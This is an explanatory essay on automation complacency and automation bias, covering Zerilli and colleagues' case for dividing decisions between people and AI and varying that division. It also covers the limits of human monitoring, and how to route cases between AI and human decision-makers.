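# Dividing Work Between People and AI, and Varying the Division, to Prevent Automation Complacency

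## Why people monitor reliable machines badly

Automation complacency is the habit of checking an automated system less often than its failures warrant, and so missing failures or noticing them late. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined it since about 1980 in cockpits, ships, cars and industrial control rooms. On most accounts it gets worse as the machine gets better, because a long run of correct operation gives the operator little reason to look. In 2019, John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan set out one proposed remedy for machine-learning systems. The machine does the parts of a task it can do almost perfectly, the person does real work on the rest, and some parts move back and forth between them over time.

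### From operator to monitor

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reports experiments with a simplified cockpit that makes the change in the job easy to see. Four gauges on a screen show temperatures and pressures. Each pointer wobbles around the middle of its scale, and now and then one drifts away, which counts as a malfunction. An operator working by hand watches all four gauges and presses a key for any that has drifted, while also keeping a moving target centred with a joystick and pumping fuel between tanks.

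Now a computer takes over the gauges. When it detects a drift, a red light comes on, the operator's keys stop working, and the computer corrects the fault in four seconds. When it misses one, a green "OK" light stays on and only the operator can catch the fault, and must do so within ten seconds of its start. There are sixteen faults every ten minutes, and the computer catches fourteen of them at the higher of its two reliability settings. The operator then has two faults to deal with instead of sixteen, and gets no alert for either.

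The two remaining faults can appear on any gauge at any moment, so catching both takes about as many glances as catching all sixteen did, and each glance is about an eighth as likely to find a fault. The instructions also conflicted. Parasuraman and colleagues told their volunteers to focus on the target and the fuel because a computer now had the gauges, but also told them that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it. Volunteers whose computer kept a constant success rate missed many of the faults it left them.

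### Complacency and automation bias

An operator at this panel can fail to act on a fault in two ways. One is complacency, as when a pointer drifts and returns unseen because the operator is busy with the fuel pumps and hasn't looked at the gauges for half a minute. The other is automation bias, which means following a machine's output, or the absence of an alarm, over other available information, including one's own judgement. For example, the operator sees the pointer well off-centre but decides the green light must be right. Automation bias can also occur in jobs without gauges, as when a caseworker believes a child is in danger but lowers that estimate after seeing a low score from software.

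The complacent operator never gets the information, while the biased operator gets it but discounts it. Neither presses the key, so an experimenter who records only key presses cannot tell them apart.

Researchers do not agree on a single definition of complacency, and Parasuraman and colleagues conceded in 1992 that the term was still poorly defined. The coding manual for NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which classifies aircraft incidents, describes a state of mind, "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance", based on an unjustified assumption that all is well. The definition at the head of this section describes a pattern of checking. A person can check too seldom without being self-satisfied, for instance because they were told to concentrate on the fuel.

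Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, went further and called complacency a folk model, roughly an everyday explanation presented as science. They argued that the term replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into things one can measure, that no observation could show it to be false, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. In the gauge example, complacency is the explanation for the missed fault, and the missed fault is the evidence of complacency. *The danger of losing situation awareness*, a later contribution to the debate, makes the same charge of circularity against a 2010 model by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. That model ties complacency to biased attention and to a loss of situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is going on.

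Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens had meanwhile answered the general criticism by defending the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust (complacency is usually explained as too much trust). They argued that many experiments support these concepts, and that researchers can measure them separately from performance, through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports. If they are right, explaining a missed fault by too much trust is not circular, because researchers could find that an operator who missed a fault had not trusted the machine too much.

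Researchers can measure complacency without relying on missed failures by counting how often operators look at the gauges, but they still have to decide how many looks would have been enough. An operator who wants to catch every fault must check each gauge at least once every ten seconds, but one who balances the gauges against the joystick and the fuel might sensibly check less often. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection still applies whenever someone infers complacency from a missed failure alone.

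### Bainbridge's ironies and the four difficulties

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the difficulties of monitoring automation. It deals mainly with industrial process plants, with examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that designers tend to regard operators as unreliable and try to automate them away. Operators are left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection for which the designers may have provided little support. The main ones are checking that the automatic system works and taking over when it does not. Bainbridge's central irony is that the more advanced the control system is, the more may depend on the human contribution.

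Zerilli and colleagues drew four difficulties from this paper and later research. These concern a monitor's capacity, attention, attitude and what the researchers call currency, which means keeping skills in practice, as a pilot must.

The first reason is limited human capacity, which no amount of diligence can fix. A computer makes decisions faster than a person and weighs more factors, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. A person monitoring it can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, that person has no better standard to judge it by, and Bainbridge called the task impossible. In automated trading, for example, a program may make many more trades based on a fault while a human trader is still diagnosing it. Bainbridge thought that when a person must follow the details,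 the computer should decide by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if this makes it somewhat less efficient.

Bainbridge relied on laboratory studies of vigilance, going back to Norman Mackworth's in the 1940s, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, so that the readings stay normal until it is beyond control.

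The difficulty of attitude is that operators come to believe they can leave the system alone. Complacency and automation bias are both forms of this difficulty, which Bainbridge said little about. It differs from fading attention, since Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that volunteers detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. When they had other work to do, they looked at that work instead. This result is slightly at odds with the half-hour limit, but faults in the gauge task come every few minutes, while in a good plant they may be months apart. A heavier load also doesn't always make people rely more on the machine. Bainbridge cites a 1972 observation by H. W. Sinaiko that operators let the computer do most of the work when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy.

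People who only monitor a process lose currency, meaning that their skills decline through disuse. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. After long enough as a monitor, the experienced operator may control it like a novice, and will have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual. The operator also won't know the current state of the plant. Operators on manual plants used to arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, if managers found that laughable, giving them time on a simulator. She noted that the first generation of monitors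 relied on skills they had learned as manual operators, which later generations would not have.

She also thought the job was a bad one because it was very boring but carried a lot of responsibility. At one automated plant she knew of, operators on the night shift switched the process to manual unless management was present.

### Fitts's list and the objection to it

If monitoring is such a poor job for a person, designers need a way to decide who should do what. Human factors researchers call this function allocation. Discussions of it usually start with Fitts, Frick and colleagues (1951), *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a report written by ten American psychologists and edited by Paul Fitts. It contains eleven statements comparing people with the machines of the day.

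| People do better at | Machines do better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Reacting fast to control signals and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns in what they see or hear | Routine, repetitive work |
| Improvising and changing procedure | Holding information briefly, then wiping it |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deduction, including calculation |
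| Induction, from cases to general rules | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgement | |

Read literally, the list implies that a designer should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. Several entries are out of date, most obviously induction, which is what machine learning does. The more serious objection is that a designer who compares people and machines function by function assumes that one can replace the other in a single function without changing the rest of the job.

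Bainbridge had already noted that automation can make the difficult parts of a task harder by taking away the easy parts, and that the list ignores how to maintain the operator's skill and motivation. Dekker and Woods (2002) rejected the whole approach in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* ("MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They argued that automation changes what kind of work people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a tally of who does what misses the main effect. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) specified that swapping one part for another works only when the parts do not interact and do not wear appreciably. They describe operating-room teams who received new equipment for monitoring patients on heart-lung bypass. Before each procedure, the teams had to plug in cables, label channels, zero the sensors and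 assign signals to one particular window to get what they came to call the "normal" screen, a display on which they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure.

De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list as a theory of what designers actually automate. They consider it simple, general and mostly borne out. They add that critics who talk of partnership between person and machine don't say explicitly whether to automate a given function, and that their idea is hard to test. Dekker and Hollnagel had made much the same criticism of complacency. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, since the list can accurately describe what designers automate and still be a poor guide to what they should automate.

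Fitts later called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". But de Winter and Dodou point out that the 1951 report by Fitts and colleagues urged great caution about assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over after a breakdown. The report warned that pilots who relied on the autopilot might lose their manual skill, and it recommended giving operators active roles. In the foreword, the committee's chairman, Morris Viteles, expected some readers to dispute the claim that people are extremely poor monitors, and wanted research to settle it.

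The objection applies to some parts of a job more than others. Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, accept that some automation leaves the operator's job unchanged, where the function needs little conscious thought or a response beyond human limits, as with traction control in a car. They think problems start when a machine takes over some of a task that a person controls consciously and leaves that person as the fallback. Anyone who proposes to divide a job therefore has to show that the machine's parts can be separated from the person's.

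### Fixed and changing divisions

Fitts's list produces a static allocation, in which the designer permanently assigns each function to a person or a machine. In a dynamic allocation, the division changes during the work. De Winter and Dodou trace the distinction to the engineer William Rouse, who asked why a task should belong to only one performer when either could do it acceptably. In a 1979 experiment by Chu and Rouse, which Bainbridge describes, the computer took over decisions when an operator controlling by hand had one other task waiting, or when an operator using an autopilot had three.

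Dynamic allocation is adaptive when the system can start a switch between automated and manual control, and adaptable when only the person can. Parasuraman and colleagues call it long-cycle automation when switches are rare, with a long automated stretch followed by a short manual one, and short-cycle automation when switches are frequent. Switching also has drawbacks. Bainbridge noted that operators need time to move from monitoring to controlling, and that they must know which tasks the computer has at any moment, or the two end up like a human team in which nobody is sure who is responsible.

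Whether changing the division of work keeps people alert is mostly a question of fact, and each kind of evidence covers part of it. Reasoning can identify what the remedy assumes, such as that jobs divide cleanly. Researchers can use formal models to calculate the best division for given rates of error and forgetting, but the results are only as good as those rates. In a simulator, researchers plant the failures and know exactly which ones a volunteer missed, though the volunteer knows that no aircraft will crash. In experiments on shared judgement, they can score the person, the AI and the pair against a known answer. Field trials test the arrangement with working professionals and real cases, but a good system may produce too few failures to analyse. Observation of drivers, pilots, airport screeners and office staff records what people do when no experimenter has set the task, but the causes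 are more open to dispute.

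## The argument for dividing the work and varying the division

Zerilli and colleagues thought that nothing directly removes people's tendency to become complacent, over-reliant or too deferential when they oversee a reliable machine. They therefore proposed designing around this tendency, which they called the control problem.

A machine that works most of the time, but not always, makes its overseer complacent, and training does not change that. A person whose only job is to monitor such a machine will therefore miss failures. Nobody should have that job where a missed failure could do serious harm. When the stakes are lower, Zerilli and colleagues would weigh each case separately.

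### Why fairly good machines are the dangerous ones

Suppose a weak tool fails in 20 cases out of 100, and its user, who has learned not to trust it, misses a tenth of those failures, so two errors get through. A better tool fails in only 5 cases out of 100, but its user has stopped looking closely and misses 60% of the failures, so three errors get through. A third tool fails once in 10,000 cases, so only one error gets through even if nobody checks. People using a nearly perfect tool are as complacent as ever, but there are almost no failures for them to miss. These numbers are invented, but they follow the curve that Zerilli and colleagues drew.

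Most of the evidence for this came from aircraft, ships, cars and process control. Zerilli and colleagues saw no reason to think that software for officials would be different. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes some evidence that it might be, from three experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc. Participants made decisions about three teachers with the help of numeric predictions from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments, and the civil servants who took part in the third followed it less.

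That counts against the idea that a computer has special authority in an office. It is weaker evidence about complacency, which is supposed to come from a long run of correct outputs, because a decision about three teachers doesn't involve one. People may also defer too much to both kinds of advice.

Zerilli and colleagues drew their evidence on training mainly from Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review. Experts were as prone to complacency as novices, and extended practice did not remove it. Explicit briefings about the risk did not weaken automation bias. Adding a second person did not help either, because people put in less effort when someone else is doing the same job. Training people in how to divide their attention might help, but Zerilli and colleagues knew of no study that showed it. They were more hopeful about accountability, since Skitka and colleagues had found in 2000 that people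 who had to answer for their accuracy showed less automation bias.

The evidence on expertise is more mixed than this suggests. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites one study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to overlook a problem the automation had not flagged. It cites another in which inexperienced radiologists were more likely than experienced ones to follow wrong advice from an AI. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* draws on research about forecasting advice to suggest that untrained overseers may be more prone to automation bias.

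In 2019, Zerilli and colleagues doubted that warning judges about the low accuracy of risk scores would do much to counter automation bias, but Zerilli has since softened his view. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a guide for the British public sector, reports emerging evidence from simulated trials that such warnings may offset some of the bias. It also says that making people answerable for their decisions seems to help.

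How much this matters depends on the size of the effect. In the example above, if a warning halved the user's misses from 60% to 30%, 1.5 errors in 100 cases would get through instead of three. The fairly good tool would then do better than the weak one, and having someone monitor it would be easier to justify. The argument holds even if training helps, as long as users still miss too many errors for the stakes. Neither the 2019 paper nor the guide gives a figure for this.

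### Three options and how they combine

For high-stakes work, Zerilli and colleagues saw three options. An organisation can use a tool so weak that nobody would trust it blindly. It can split the task and automate only some parts. Or it can wait until the machine is close to perfect.

Using a weak tool sounds perverse, but Zerilli and colleagues argue that it may be worthwhile if the tool uses information that the person lacks. Their main example is software that estimates whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole, using statistical patterns in databases far too large for a judge to study. It might also offset the effect of tiredness on judges' decisions. They still urge great caution, because as the software improves it moves into the dangerous middle of the curve, and judges who used to double-check it may not notice that they have stopped. The option also assumes that people stay alert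 around bad tools, but some simulator experiments have found complacency there too. Zerilli and colleagues put catch trials in the same category, since planting failures deliberately makes a good system less reliable.

Splitting a task between a person and an AI helps only when the person can safely ignore the automated parts, so those parts must be almost perfectly reliable. Zerilli and colleagues rejected the idea that doing half of a task would by itself keep a person attentive to the other half. Parasuraman's volunteers monitored the gauges well only when they had nothing else to do, so giving people real work can make their monitoring worse if the automated part still needs it.

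They recommend this combination, which they called "dynamic/complementary allocation of function". Dividing a task helps because it is easier to find a tool that does a small part almost flawlessly than one that does the whole task that well. In 2019 they judged that automatic gearboxes, automatic headlights and basic cruise control met that standard, but that no car could drive itself that well.

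However, the errors in small pieces add up. If software gets each part right 999 times in 1,000, and a decision has ten automated parts whose errors are independent, all ten are right with probability 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.99, so about one decision in a hundred contains an error. If a designer divides the task into more automated parts, each tool has to be more accurate to keep the overall error rate from rising.

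The table sets out the combinations, with the examples that Zerilli and colleagues gave.

| Machine's share | Quality of the tool | What the person does | Example | Their advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole decision | Plainly weak | Makes the same decision, with the tool's help | Medical diagnostic tools | Proceed with caution |
| One part | Plainly weak | Works on that part as well as the others | Reoffending risk scores | Proceed with caution |
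| One part | Mostly reliable | Monitors it | Cars that steer and brake while the driver watches the road | Avoid |
| One part | Near perfect | Works only on the other parts | New Zealand's accident claims system | Recommended |
| Whole decision | Near perfect | Nothing | Fully self-driving cars, eventually | Recommended |

### Splitting a decision into d0, d1, d2 and d3

Zerilli and colleagues illustrated the recommended arrangement, called complementary coupling, with a decision made up of four smaller decisions, d0, d1, d2 and d3. The person makes the first three, the software makes d3, and neither redoes the other's part. Because the software is better at d3, the person can ignore that decision and concentrate on the rest.

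If the software for d3 is weak, the person has to take d3 as well, with the software's help. In this arrangement, called supplementary coupling, the person and the software answer the same question, but by different methods or from different information. Zerilli and colleagues compared the software's role to that of an expert witness who helps a judge decide on a sentence.

The running example is border control, where the whole decision is whether to admit a traveller. That decision could be divided into customs clearance (d0), the search for drugs (d1), an interview about the purpose of the visit (d2) and the passport check (d3). Automatic SmartGate gates already check electronic passports, while customs officials and sniffer dogs handle the parts that nobody can automate well.

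If the gate is near-perfect, officers don't need to look at passports and can spend their time on bags and interviews. If the gate is poor, an officer has to examine every passport and treat the gate's result as one more piece of evidence. The arrangement to avoid is the one in between, where the gate is nearly always right and an officer monitors a screen of green ticks in case it isn't.

Supplementary coupling gives the border agency a second opinion on each passport but saves it little work, while complementary coupling does the reverse. People are also not very good at combining the two opinions. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* found that people with a decision aid tend to follow some of its advice while also trying to contribute, and that they usually do worse than they could because they give the aid too much or too little weight.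 It concludes, much as Zerilli and colleagues do, that people and aids should team up only when their abilities complement each other.

### The six design principles

Zerilli and colleagues turned the argument into six principles, which designers can use to plan a system or judge an existing one. Under *division of labour*, the design makes clear which tasks the person does and which the computer does. For example, a border officer should know that the gate checks passports.

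Under *complementarity*, people keep the parts of the work they do better than the machine. Zerilli and colleagues list communication, symbolic reasoning, forming concepts, empathy and intuition, provided the decision calls for them. Intuition, for example, may be excellent for casting an actor but terrible for guessing whether a stranger will reoffend. This division is close to Fitts's list, but under complementarity people also must not change the machine's results. Zerilli and colleagues add that in many cases people perhaps shouldn't see those results at all, because human adjustments tend to introduce errors.

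*Dynamism* means handing parts of the work back and forth between people and automation where this improves performance. A driver does this by switching off cruise control and using the accelerator. Dynamism adds flexibility and also gives people practice, which addresses the loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

The remaining principles are looser. *Co-evolution* means designers should leave some of the tool open for users to adapt, because users' needs change as they work with it. *Pragmatism* means fitting the tool to existing practices, even ones that look archaic. For example, people didn't throw out their paper address books as soon as they bought mobile phones. *Context-sensitivity* lets designers rank the other principles differently for each decision and trade one off against another.

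That last principle gives designers a lot of freedom. Tasks don't move back and forth between people and the machine in New Zealand's accident claims system, yet Zerilli and colleagues treated it as a model because they thought switching would not improve performance there. They regard dividing the work as necessary but varying the division as optional. Co-evolution and complementarity are also in tension, since co-evolution lets users reshape a system while complementarity bars them from touching its results. Perhaps users may change which parts the machine handles but not overrule it case by case, though Zerilli and colleagues don't settle this in the 2019 paper.

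In the 2024 guide, Zerilli and colleagues present the six principles again, with small changes, as a checklist for officials who buy software. They strengthen the pragmatism principle, writing that automated systems "should yield to existing practices". They still bar interfering with outputs, but no longer suggest that people need not know what the outputs are.

### When a part can change hands

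In 2019, Zerilli and colleagues thought switching was safe only where the person and the machine were about equally good at the part being switched, with the machine perhaps slightly better, because otherwise performance would drop whenever the weaker one took over. The 2024 guide keeps this condition and warns about mismatches in either direction. The division of labour "should be stark" where one is clearly better than the other.

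Leaving the machine unwatched during its turn is also safer when it does the task about as well as the person. If a driver and cruise control hold a steady speed about equally well, an hour of unsupervised cruise control should produce about as many errors as an hour of manual driving.

But the condition is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. Zerilli and colleagues say that software should not take over any part of a high-stakes decision unless it is significantly better than a person at that part. If the software is much better, though, the condition rules out switching the part between them, so the two rules, read literally, leave no part of a high-stakes decision that a person and the software could take turns doing.

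They can both hold if the standard is absolute, requiring nearly perfect performance rather than a large lead over a person. Both a person and a machine can hold a car at a steady speed almost perfectly, for example. But the parts that can move between them are then mostly the easy ones. Practising these keeps a person occupied, but the skills that a monitor most needs in an emergency are the difficult ones. Where the machine is far ahead, the person never gets the part back and gradually forgets how to do it. To keep the skill, an organisation could accept somewhat worse results during practice turns, or it could move the practice to a simulator, as Bainbridge suggested. Zerilli and colleagues did not work out how much worse the results would be.

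People and machines that start out equally good at a task may not stay that way. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and asks when the lawyer loses the feel for a strategic omission. Even if the lawyer and the software started out equal, they probably aren't after two years. Regularly handing drafting back to the lawyer would slow the lawyer's decline, but the software may also have improved, and the lawyer's practice wouldn't change that.

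Zerilli has continued to favour switching. Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller (2022) review research on teams of people and AI in *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence*. They suggest that dynamic allocation and telling users how confident and accurate the system is may each do more to keep users vigilant than having the algorithm explain itself. Their emphasis differs from that of 2019 in that they expect reducing people's aversion to AI to matter more, in the longer term, than reducing over-reliance.

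### Who catches the machine's errors

In a complementary division nobody checks the gate's results, so nobody at the border will notice when it passes a forged passport. Zerilli and colleagues reply that a gate above the reliability threshold is nearly perfect. It makes too few errors to justify having a person watch for them, and that person might do harm by overruling correct results.

The second half of that answer has a good deal of support. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents and concluded that people cannot reliably do the checking that the policies call for. People override algorithms in the wrong cases, and explanations can make them trust wrong recommendations more. Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, gives a further reason, which is that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones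 and so follow an AI's advice least where it would help them most. Himmelreich recommends committing in advance to defer to the AI.

Still, someone has to establish that the gate is near perfect, and to keep checking as passports and forgers change. For 95% confidence that a gate errs less than once in 10,000 cases, an auditor needs to examine about 30,000 randomly chosen cases and find no errors. (With no errors in *n* cases, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/*n*.) The auditor also needs a more accurate way of finding the right answer than the gate's.

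Auditing thirty thousand passports, almost all of them correctly checked, is the sort of work in which people stop paying attention, so it brings back part of the monitoring job. The auditor does have advantages over an officer at a screen, because the work can stop and start and nobody is waiting in the queue. But an organisation that removes its monitors because of a measured error rate should know who measured it and how.

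Green would move much of the checking to before the system goes into use. An agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight it plans actually works, and the public would have to review and approve that justification. An algorithm that needs frequent overrides should be improved or dropped. This fits well with a reliability threshold, which nobody would otherwise enforce. Review before use can keep out bad systems, but it won't catch the occasional bad result from a system that has been approved.

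Design can help with that in some cases. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and Zerilli and colleagues agreed, except for software that classifies objects. They thought such software should report how much something resembles a chair instead of jumping from "chair" to another category. An officer will notice a gate that jams, but one that passes a forgery looks as if it is working.

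Jovchevski and colleagues prefer to keep the person working on the same part of the task as the machine and to make it harder to agree with the machine. They distinguish weak automation bias, where someone follows the machine without consulting easily available contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, where someone follows the machine despite having seen that evidence. They propose two remedies, a "reflection machine" that prompts users to reconsider their decision and a "defeater", a philosopher's term for a reason against holding a belief.

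Friction preserves the second opinion that complementary coupling removes, but it takes effort on every case, including the great majority in which the machine is right. In the 2024 guide, Zerilli and colleagues note that the more a system forces officials to pay attention, the less they are likely to like it. Friction doesn't seem worthwhile for a gate that is wrong once in 10,000 times, but it may be for a diagnostic tool that is wrong once in 20, where complementary coupling isn't available anyway.

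### Whether "better than human" is enough

Zerilli and colleagues describe their threshold as "near perfect (better-than-human)", which treats two different standards as the same. They list case prediction software among the systems that can run with no person involved. One program they cite predicted rulings of the US Supreme Court with 75% accuracy, against 60% for a group of 83 legal experts. Another predicted outcomes at the European Court of Human Rights with 79% accuracy on average. The first program clearly beat the experts, but it was wrong one time in four, which is too often to count as near perfect.

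If the standard is relative, the comparison should also include the person and the machine working together, since an organisation gives up that team when it removes the person. The 2024 guide adds this comparison, saying that a system might replace its users when it performs better than a person or a human–AI team on the measures that matter.

Counting errors also doesn't measure how much harm they do. Suppose an officer makes ten errors in 1,000 cases, each doing one unit of harm, while a machine makes one error in 1,000 that does 50 units. The machine makes a tenth as many errors but does five times as much harm. According to an article on Robohub, a robotics website, an algorithm needs to be very accurate where the penalty for error is high, but can be fairly inaccurate where the penalty is low, as with film recommendations. Software errors can also be linked, which individual officers'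 errors usually aren't. A forger who finds a weakness in one gate can use it at every gate running the same program.

Zerilli and colleagues offer no formula for this, but one of their examples suggests a partial answer. New Zealand's claims software can accept claims but not decline them, so its mistakes may waste money without wrongly refusing anyone. A designer who cannot make serious errors rare enough may be able to prevent the machine from making them. This works only when one kind of error is much worse than the other. It may not work at a border, for example, where wrongly admitting someone and wrongly turning someone away can both be serious.

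Some objections have nothing to do with accuracy. *Justice by Algorithm* argues that algorithms in criminal sentencing would need strict limits even if they equalled human judgement. Part of the value of a sentence is that it condemns the offence, and the paper holds that using an algorithm threatens this value, even when the algorithm only advises. Jovchevski and colleagues similarly hold that people in high-stakes roles have a duty to exercise their own judgement. Zerilli and several co-authors (2021) gave control its own chapter in *A Citizen’s Guide to Artificial Intelligence*, and a review published by LSE (2021) complained that the problem belonged with responsibility and legitimacy. The complaint also applies to the 2019 paper, since an agency can use its threshold to judge how well a machine would decide, but not to settle whether the machine should be allowed to.

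The law sometimes answers that question. ILANZ's *Algorithmic decision-making and the control problem* (2019), slides from a conference of New Zealand's in-house lawyers, warns public bodies against improper delegation, where an official rubber-stamps someone else's advice, and fettering discretion, where an official blindly follows a policy. Complementary coupling makes the delegation open and deliberate, so a public body may need a statute that allows it. Australia's Migration Act, for example, lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions.

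The difficulty is greater in the European Union. *Automation bias in the AI Act* explains that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and that providers must make it possible for overseers to be aware of automation bias. A design that bars people from seeing the machine's output is hard to reconcile with this. The requirement also relies on awareness, which Zerilli and colleagues had found to be a weak remedy. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025) concedes that adding a human to a decision does not in itself ensure better outcomes, but it proposes structuring oversight more carefully rather than removing the overseer.

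### Whether decisions come apart

The proposal depends on being able to divide a decision into parts that don't affect one another. Young and Stanton made a similar point about driving. Zerilli and colleagues mostly assume that decisions can be divided this way, and the assumption looks easy to meet in border control. A traveller must have a valid passport and carry only permitted goods, and failing either test is enough to stop them. An agency can combine the results by a fixed rule, and the person who searches the bags doesn't need to know the result from the passport gate.

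Even here, separate checks can lose information. Suppose about one traveller in 1,000 is a smuggler, and a slightly odd passport and a slightly odd interview answer are each ten times as common among smugglers as among other travellers. Either sign alone raises the odds that a traveller is a smuggler to about 1 in 100. Both together, if they are independent, raise them to about 1 in 10. If officers search anyone whose odds are above 1 in 50, a traveller with both signs will pass the gate and the interview, though an officer who knew about both signs would order a search. The gate could report the odd passport to the officer, but then the officer would again have to interpret the gate's output.

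Many decisions are harder to divide than this one. A judge setting bail has to weigh the risk of reoffending against other considerations, such as the defendant's liberty, and there is no fixed rule for weighing them. If software takes the risk estimate as its d3, the judge still has to know the result in order to weigh it. Green cites experiments with simulated bail and sentencing decisions, which suggest that seeing a risk score led judges, law students and laypeople to put more weight on risk relative to other considerations. The software supplied only d3, but it changed how people dealt with d0, d1 and d2 without their realising it.

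Barring people from the output would prevent this, but only where someone else, or a fixed rule, can put the parts together. For bail, a fixed rule would have to set in advance how much risk outweighs how much liberty. Some would welcome such a rule as more consistent. Others would say that weighing the two in each case is the judge's job, and that removing it automates the whole decision while appearing to automate only part of it.

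Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use the theory of computation to distinguish trivial monitoring, a single human action at the end of the process, and a more involved exchange between person and AI. The border fits the second of these fairly well, if the gate does its check and an officer then finishes the job. In an involved exchange, each answer can change what the other party does next, as when a doctor orders a test because of an AI's suggestion and the result changes the suggestion. That makes it difficult to say where d2 stops and d3 starts, and dividing the task more finely creates more places where the parts have to fit together.

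Designers can test for this before they divide a job. They can give one group of officers the machine's result for d3, withhold it from another group, and compare how the two groups decide d0, d1 and d2. If the answers match, and the officers without the result did not need it, the division is probably safe. If the answers differ, the designers must find out which group decided better, because the result may have biased the officers who saw it or given them useful information that a complementary division would withhold.

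## Models of who should take which case, and what practice costs

When a decision can't be divided into parts, an organisation can still divide the cases, with the AI making the whole decision in some and a person making it in the rest. Routing means sending each case to whichever is more likely to get it right. It gives people real work, as Zerilli and colleagues wanted, and researchers can calculate how much it could improve accuracy. Handing cases back to keep people in practice is harder to justify, because a person then decides some cases that the AI is more likely to get right.

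### Routing by confidence

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built a simple router for fact-checking sentences written by Google's Gemini model. Their AI searched the web for evidence and judged whether each sentence was accurate. They ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, and took the most common verdict as the AI's answer. The AI's confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict, so if 45 of 50 valid runs called a sentence accurate, the confidence was 0.9.

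The router kept the AI's verdict when that number was above a threshold of 0.62. Otherwise, it used the majority verdict of several people who had judged the sentence without help, which it did for 280 of the 1,918 sentences.

The combination did slightly better than the AI alone. Jain and colleagues gave two reasons for this. First, the confidence scores were fairly well calibrated, meaning about 90% of the answers with a confidence of 0.9 were right. Second, people's errors were partly independent of the AI's, so their accuracy fell less than the AI's on the low-confidence sentences.

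A fixed threshold for the AI's confidence doesn't account for how good the person is at the particular case. Say an AI is 60% sure about each of two X-rays, and a radiologist has an 80% chance of reading the first correctly but a 50% chance with the second. A threshold of 62% sends both to the radiologist, though the AI would probably do better on the second.

A method called learning to defer takes the person's chances into account. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trace it back to Chow's work in 1957 on classifiers that can decline to answer. Later researchers added a model of what happens after the classifier declines. In the standard version, the system learns from past cases that include both the true answer and the expert's answer. It trains a classifier, which answers, and a "rejector", which decides whether to pass the case on. Every wrong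 final answer costs one point, whoever gave it. The rule with the lowest expected cost is to defer whenever

P(person is right | this case) ≥ P(AI's best answer is right | this case).

The threshold router is a special case of this rule, in which the person's chance of being right is the same for every case.

### Opportunity and risk

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) defines two quantities that limit what any router can gain. The *opportunity* is the share of cases that the person gets right and the AI gets wrong, and the *risk* is the share that the AI gets right and the person gets wrong. Here is an invented example with 100 cases.

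| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 70 | 6 |
| Person wrong | 18 | 6 |

The AI is right in 88 cases and the person in 76. Both are right in 70 cases, only the AI is right in 18 (the risk), and only the person is right in 6 (the opportunity). A perfect router picks the right answer whenever either of them has it, so it gets 70 + 18 + 6 = 94 cases right.

That is 6 more than the AI, which is the opportunity, and 18 more than the person, which is the risk. This holds for any numbers, because the AI's score is the cases both get right plus the risk, the person's score is the cases both get right plus the opportunity, and the perfect router's score is all three added together. Perfect routing therefore beats the AI by the opportunity and the person by the risk, so it beats the better of the two by whichever amount is smaller.

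Real routers send the person some cases that only the AI would get right, and leave the AI some that only the person would. Suppose a router sends the person 20 cases, including 4 of the 6 where only the person is right and 5 of the 18 where only the AI is. The other 11 don't affect the score, because the person and the AI are both right or both wrong. The final score is 88 + 4 − 5 = 87, which is worse than the AI alone, even though the router found two-thirds of the cases where only the person is right. When the AI is clearly better overall, there are many more cases where only the AI is right than where only the person is, so the router has to be quite selective about what it sends to the person.

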